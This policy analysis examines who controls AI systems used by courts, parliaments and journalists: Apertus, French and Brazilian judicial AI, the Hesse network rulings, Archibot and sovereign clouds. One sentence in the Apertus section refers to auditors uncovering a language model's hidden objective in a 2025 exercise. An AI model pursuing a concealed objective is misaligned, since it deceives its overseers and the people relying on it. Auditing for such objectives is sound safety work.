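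### Apertus, a model paid for by the Swiss public

Running a foreign model in-house doesn't satisfy everyone. Tages-Anzeiger's *Bundesrat experimentiert mit eigener KI* (2025) covers the Swiss government's trial of a chatbot called Gov-GPT on its own machines. A commentary from the Swiss university EPFL welcomed the local hosting but objected to the model, Meta's Llama. Meta has not published Llama's training data, and the commentary questioned whether Switzerland should still rely on an American product. EPFL had a stake in this because it was helping to build a Swiss alternative.

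EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released that alternative, Apertus, in September 2025. It comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The public paid for it, mainly through funding from the ETH Board, which oversees the two universities, and computing time on Alps, the national supercomputer. The developers estimated that repeating the main training run of the larger model would take 4,096 chips about 90 days, or 8.8 million chip-hours. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $18 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

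The Apertus team published the model's weights, training code and intermediate versions, along with the means to reconstruct the training data, under a licence that permits almost any use. The data came to about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and about 40 per cent of it was not in English. The developers left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the opt-out.

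An outsider can therefore investigate a suspected slant in Apertus more thoroughly than one in Llama. Suppose a clerk notices that the model describes a Swiss bank's collapse in oddly gentle terms. A researcher could search the training data to see whether critical articles are missing, then test earlier versions of the model to see when the tone appeared. Such access helped teams find the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 exercise. But few institutions have the staff for such a search, and repeating the whole training would require a supercomputer.

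On the developers' set of general language tests, the larger Apertus averaged 67.5 per cent, against 67.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. Those two came out in July and September 2024, so Apertus was about a year behind comparable open models when it appeared. It was weaker at mathematics and programming. At one byte per parameter, its weights take 70 GB, so two 80 GB chips could run it with memory left over.

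The Swiss government appoints the ETH Board, and the Federal Supreme Court rules on appeals that involve the government. But the government cannot withdraw or alter the court's downloaded copy of Apertus, and the published data would make it harder to hide a deliberate slant. The risk to a court is much greater when the executive also runs the servers.

### When the supplier is the ministry

A report for France's justice ministry recommends giving everyone in the justice system access to AI, with tools from 2026 for 12 priority tasks that the ministry calls the most useful and feasible. A ministry can buy for every court at once, so judges in a small town would get the same tool as judges in Paris. But French prosecutors answer to the justice minister, so if the ministry ran the servers, a judge's questions to the AI about a weak prosecution case would be stored on machines controlled by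 the prosecutors' superior.

The executive has already tried an AI assistant with its own staff in the finance and justice ministries, in a trial evaluated by DITP (2026), the government's department for public-sector reform. The questionnaires went only to finance staff, of whom 1,359 answered the first and 874 the second, three months later. People who had stopped using the assistant may have been less likely to reply. The evidence from justice staff comes from 20 interviews and from focus groups with 33 participants. Both also included finance ministry staff, so there is too little evidence to show how judges would use the assistant.

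The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, plans to run its own AI system. Administrative courts decide whether public authorities have acted lawfully, so the government is often a party. New cases in the lower administrative courts rose from 257,000 in 2023 to 370,000 in the year to September 2026. In response, the Conseil d'État is buying dedicated secure servers and creating an AI assistant for the administrative courts, with experiments in analysing claims and drafting, according to its *Rentrée 2026* (2026). It expects to introduce these between late 2026 and the end of 2027, so there are no results yet.

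A self-hosted model could handle the volume. If each case had 50 pages and each page 500 tokens, a year's new cases would come to 9.25 billion tokens. A single server processing 5,000 tokens a second would finish in about three weeks. Drafting and answering questions would take longer, and the court would need spare capacity for busy hours.

Until then, staff may use outside chatbots, but the Conseil d'État's *Charte d'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle au sein de la juridiction administrative* forbids them to upload pleadings, case documents or draft judgments. It also warns that a model trained mostly on English-language sources may import common-law ideas that do not fit French law. The charter lists "strategic autonomy" as one of seven principles for systems the courts build themselves.

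In a 2025 report, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, found that developing tools in-house had cost it much less than hiring contractors and gave it better control of its data. It could host the tools on its own servers or in a secure cloud. Lower courts have fewer programmers, so they may not get the same results.

The same difficulty arises for legislators in France, where the tax authority adapted Meta's Llama 2 to summarise parliamentary amendments for officials preparing the government's response.

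### The Hesse court network

German judges faced a similar problem before modern chatbots existed. In the state of Hesse, an agency under the finance ministry ran the computer network on which judges wrote and stored their drafts, and its administrators had the technical ability to open those files. Several judges objected that this threatened their independence and asked that the judiciary run the network itself.

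In 2010, a Hessian disciplinary and service court for judges ruled partly in their favor. It held that the agency could run the network only if the justice ministry set binding rules on how administrators handled documents from judges' decision-making. The judges' elected representatives also had to be able to check compliance jointly with the ministry, on equal terms.

The judges appealed because they still wanted the network taken away from the executive. The Federal Court of Justice dismissed their appeal in October 2011, and the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up their complaint in January 2013. Under these rulings, judicial independence does not entitle judges to their own network, and an administrator's technical ability to open a file does not by itself violate that independence. A violation depends on whether anyone uses that ability to monitor or influence judges, and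 whether the rules prevent such use. Hesse later created an IT office for its justice system and a control commission that includes judges.

The rulings are a sensible compromise for a file network. Every network needs administrators, and a small judiciary may not be able to hire good ones. German law also recognises that pressure on a judge can be psychological. A judge who thinks an official may read her drafts could write more cautiously, even if nobody opens them, much as an editor may soften a story about a vendor that would never retaliate. She has less reason to worry if judges' representatives can inspect the access records.

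The Hesse safeguards would protect a judge's prompts to an AI model reasonably well, and those prompts are at least as revealing as drafts. The safeguards would do less to prevent slant in the model's answers, because the Hesse network only stored what judges wrote. If a ministry chose the system prompt for a judges' assistant, it could influence thousands of drafts without opening any of them. Judges' representatives would therefore need the right to read the system prompt, approve changes to it and test the assistant's answers.

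### What European and UN bodies recommend

International guidance goes further than the German courts did. The Consultative Council of European Judges, which advises the Council of Europe, wants judges involved in designing and running court technology, and warned in a 2023 opinion against letting others use it to influence decisions. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argued in a 2025 report that judiciaries themselves should decide whether and how to use AI. The UN's 1985 basic principles on judicial independence also require states to give courts enough resources to do their work properly.

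These documents do not bind courts the way a judgment does, and they leave practical details open, but they matter more as the number of digital court tools grows. By early 2026, CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's body on the efficiency of justice, had catalogued 176 such tools, mostly European, 51 of them added in 2025.

### Brazil's judiciary as its own supplier

Brazil comes closest to what the UN rapporteur recommends. Its courts had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and their workload makes AI attractive. Each judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article unrelated to the Pakistani tool of that name, describes how the courts build their own generative AI systems, such as ASSIS, the state court of Rio de Janeiro's assistant.

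The National Council of Justice, an administrative body within the judiciary, sets the rules and runs Codex, a store of data from more than 337 million cases that courts can use to develop and train models. No ministry acts as an intermediary between Brazilian judges and these systems. Ferrari is a Brazilian federal judge who helped write the current rules, so her account has an insider's knowledge and probably an insider's sympathies.

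Those rules, which the council issued in March 2025, sort AI tools by risk and require regular review of the riskiest ones. A judge may use generative AI to summarise a file or help with a draft, but may not ask it how to decide the case. Some of the Pakistani judges' prompts to JudgeGPT would have broken this rule. A Brazilian court could enforce the rule on its own system by checking the logs, but it would have to read judges' prompts, which is what the Hessian judges feared.

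In-house systems have not ended dependence on vendors. Brazilian judges started using ChatGPT and Claude on their own initiative to summarise documents, transcribe hearings and write preliminary analyses. A court's own system may also run on a vendor's model.

### Leaked documents and parliamentary archives

Datashare, a free program from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), lets reporters analyse files with AI on a laptop disconnected from the internet. It turns scanned pages into searchable text, then uses small language-processing models to list the people, organisations and places in the files. ICIJ also runs a shared version on a server, where reporters from different outlets can search the same leak. For the Pandora Papers, published in 2021, more than 600 journalists from 150 outlets worked on 11.9 million files about offshore companies.

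Datashare's models find and sort documents. They can miss a name, but because they don't write text, they can't describe a company's conduct too favorably. A reporter who also wants summaries can run a small open-weight model alongside Datashare. The reporter with the leaked port contract could run both on one machine.

Parliaments have also commissioned their own tools. In July 2025 the Italian Chamber of Deputies presented three that teams from universities and research centres developed after a public call. One helps the Chamber's research staff, one helps write amendments, and one answers the public's questions about deputies. A parliament that commissions a tool can write its conditions on servers, logs and system prompts into the contract before anyone depends on the product.

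The European Parliament, by contrast, uses a commercial model for its archives. Its assistant, Archibot, runs on Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud and answers questions about roughly 2.1 million documents. Anthropic says in its own publicity that Archibot cut the time for searching and analysing documents by 80 per cent. A comparison with a good ordinary search engine would be more informative.

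Using Claude in Archibot is less risky than using it to prepare a hearing. Most of the material is public, so Amazon learns little from the documents, although researchers' questions may reveal what they are looking into. Losing access would be an inconvenience, since the documents would stay in the archive. Biased answers are the larger worry, because people may rely on Archibot for the history of laws that affect Anthropic. Someone asking how the Parliament came to regulate AI should open the documents Archibot cites and search the archive directly.

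Consistent with this, the Parliament later switched off the AI features built into its members' devices, which hold confidential emails and drafts. The Swiss court makes a similar distinction in ChatTF, sending commercial models only what it could safely reveal.

### Sovereign clouds from American companies

Many institutions cannot run their own servers but don't want their data within reach of the US government. In spring and summer 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all announced or expanded "sovereign clouds", which keep such customers' data and operations in Europe. The three companies had a lot of business to protect, as *When Governments Pull the Plug* (Christakis, 2025) puts their combined share of Europe's cloud market at more than 72 per cent.

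| Product | Who operates it | What still depends on the American company |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, with staff living in the EU | Ownership, software and updates |
| Microsoft's sovereign public cloud | Microsoft, with European staff overseeing access | Ownership, software and updates |
| Google's cloud through S3NS in France | S3NS, a subsidiary of the French company Thales | Software and updates |
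| Disconnected versions | The customer or a local partner | Software, licences and new versions |

Ownership is the main weakness of the first two products in the table. Microsoft announced its sovereign cloud in the same month that its French legal director told the French Senate he could not rule out US access to French data. European staff can refuse a casual request from headquarters, but a US court order would be addressed to a company that may still legally control the data, and nobody knows how those staff would respond.

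Some products let customers hold their own encryption keys. This protects stored files and old chats, because the cloud company has only scrambled text to hand over. It protects prompts less well during processing, because the model needs readable text to produce an answer, and that text must be on the server at least briefly. Special chips can shield it from the server's operator during that time, but the customer then has to trust the chips' maker and the cloud company's setup of them.

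S3NS offers better protection against data demands because a French company runs it. SecNumCloud, the French security agency's certification scheme for clouds, limits any one non-European shareholder to 24 per cent and all of them together to 39 per cent. A US order to Google would achieve little if Google could not reach the data. But Google still writes the software, and a ban on updates would slowly make the service unsafe.

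Moving to a European cloud also puts the customer within reach of European governments. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and office software. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services shortly before the hearing. There is no public sign that the EU ordered the suspension. Christakis thinks Microsoft probably cut Nayara off first and worked out afterwards what the sanctions allowed.

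An Indian court that used a European cloud to escape American pressure would therefore have to consider a new source of pressure. Christakis stresses that such cases are rare, and he thinks completely separate national systems would usually be wasteful. They would still need updates and parts from abroad, and might receive security fixes more slowly. A Swiss legal briefing, Mondaq's *Cloud usage and digital sovereignty*, likewise concludes that every option carries some risk, including servers on the institution's own premises.

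### Four questions about control

Calling a system "sovereign" or "in-house" does little to show whether a court or newspaper is independent of the people it scrutinizes. The cases suggest it is more useful to ask who holds administrator rights, who sees the logs, who sets the budget and who chooses the updates.

| System | Administrator rights | Logs | Budget | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTF's open models | The court's IT department | The court | Parliament, on the court's own draft | The court |
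| A judges' assistant run by a justice ministry | The ministry | The ministry, unless rules prevent it | The ministry | The ministry |
| Datashare on a laptop | The reporter | The reporter | ICIJ's donors | The reporter |
| Archibot | The European Parliament and Amazon | The Parliament, subject to Amazon's terms | The Parliament | Anthropic and Amazon |

Administrator rights matter most because whoever has them usually has the other rights too. An administrator can switch on logging, change the system prompt or replace the model. If a court has to use the executive's administrators, it should at least require two people to approve sensitive changes and keep a record that the administrators cannot edit. As a further safeguard, the Hesse ruling has judges' representatives check compliance.

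Prompt logs can be dangerous even when they stay in-house. A court president who could read a junior judge's prompts would learn which cases the judge found difficult. A newspaper owner who could read an investigations desk's prompts would gain similar insight into its work. Many systems can record how much people use them without keeping what they type, which is enough for planning capacity.

A government can use the budget to restrict an AI system that it cannot legally interfere with. In October 2026 the French government was considering limits on civil servants' use of AI because per-token charges had raised its bills, according to La Lettre's *David Amiel cherche à freiner les dépenses des agents de l'État* (2026). If judges used the ministry's assistant, a similar cost-saving limit could apply to them in the middle of a large case against the state. The administrative courts have their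 own programme in the national budget, as an Assemblée nationale report on the 2026 finance bill shows. Swiss law goes further by requiring the government to pass the federal courts' draft budget to parliament unchanged.

Control of updates includes the ability to refuse an update or leave a vendor. Evidence to a French parliamentary inquiry defined digital sovereignty partly as being able to replace any component of a system with an alternative, and having the skills to judge the choices (Assemblée nationale records the hearing). The Swiss court has shown that it can replace components by changing its models. A court that had a sovereign model but nobody who knew how to replace it would still depend on whoever installed it.

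### Sharing a host

Smaller institutions could afford these protections by sharing servers and staff. In the earlier estimate, self-hosting cost $1,230 per user per year for 500 users and $206 for 5,000. Ten courts with 500 users each would together pay $6.15 million a year for separate systems and $1.03 million for a joint one.

A single failure in a joint system could stop the work of all ten courts. The courts could guard against this with two sites, each able to handle all the work. That would take six servers instead of four and raise the yearly cost by $215,000. At $249 per user, the joint system would still cost about a fifth as much as separate ones. The estimate leaves out the space and secure connection that the second site would need.

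French universities are planning something similar. CSIESR's *Expérimentation Mistral 2026* (2026) describes a design in which a program distributes requests among models, including versions of Mistral's, in several data centres. The listed equipment includes four Nvidia H100 chips and two H200s, which a group of courts could obtain. In Switzerland, the audit of the Federal Supreme Court's AI also covered what the court could share with the other federal courts.

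Courts need stricter separation than universities. The Conseil d'État manages the lower administrative courts and also hears appeals from them. If it runs their AI assistant, it could store the prompts of a judge whose ruling it may later review. The assistant may also make the Conseil d'État's precedents easier to follow than to question. The Collège de déontologie de la juridiction administrative (2025), which advises these courts on ethics, insisted that judges stay free to depart from precedent and said it would pay particular attention to transparency about internal AI systems.

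Separate encryption keys for each court would prevent courts from reading each other's stored prompts, though administrators could still see text while the model was processing it. An outside operator answerable to a board with elected judges from every level would reduce the temptation to look. Each court should also have the right to take a copy of the model and its own data if it leaves.

Publishers also compete with each other, so a newspaper will not put its best leak on a server that a rival's engineers can open. ICIJ's partners can share a server because they are all working on the same story and agree on a publication date. For everyday reporting, newspapers could share a technician and instructions for setting up a model, while each keeps its own machine. A shared technician with passwords to every machine would recreate the problem, so each newsroom would have to grant access for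 each repair and withdraw it afterwards.
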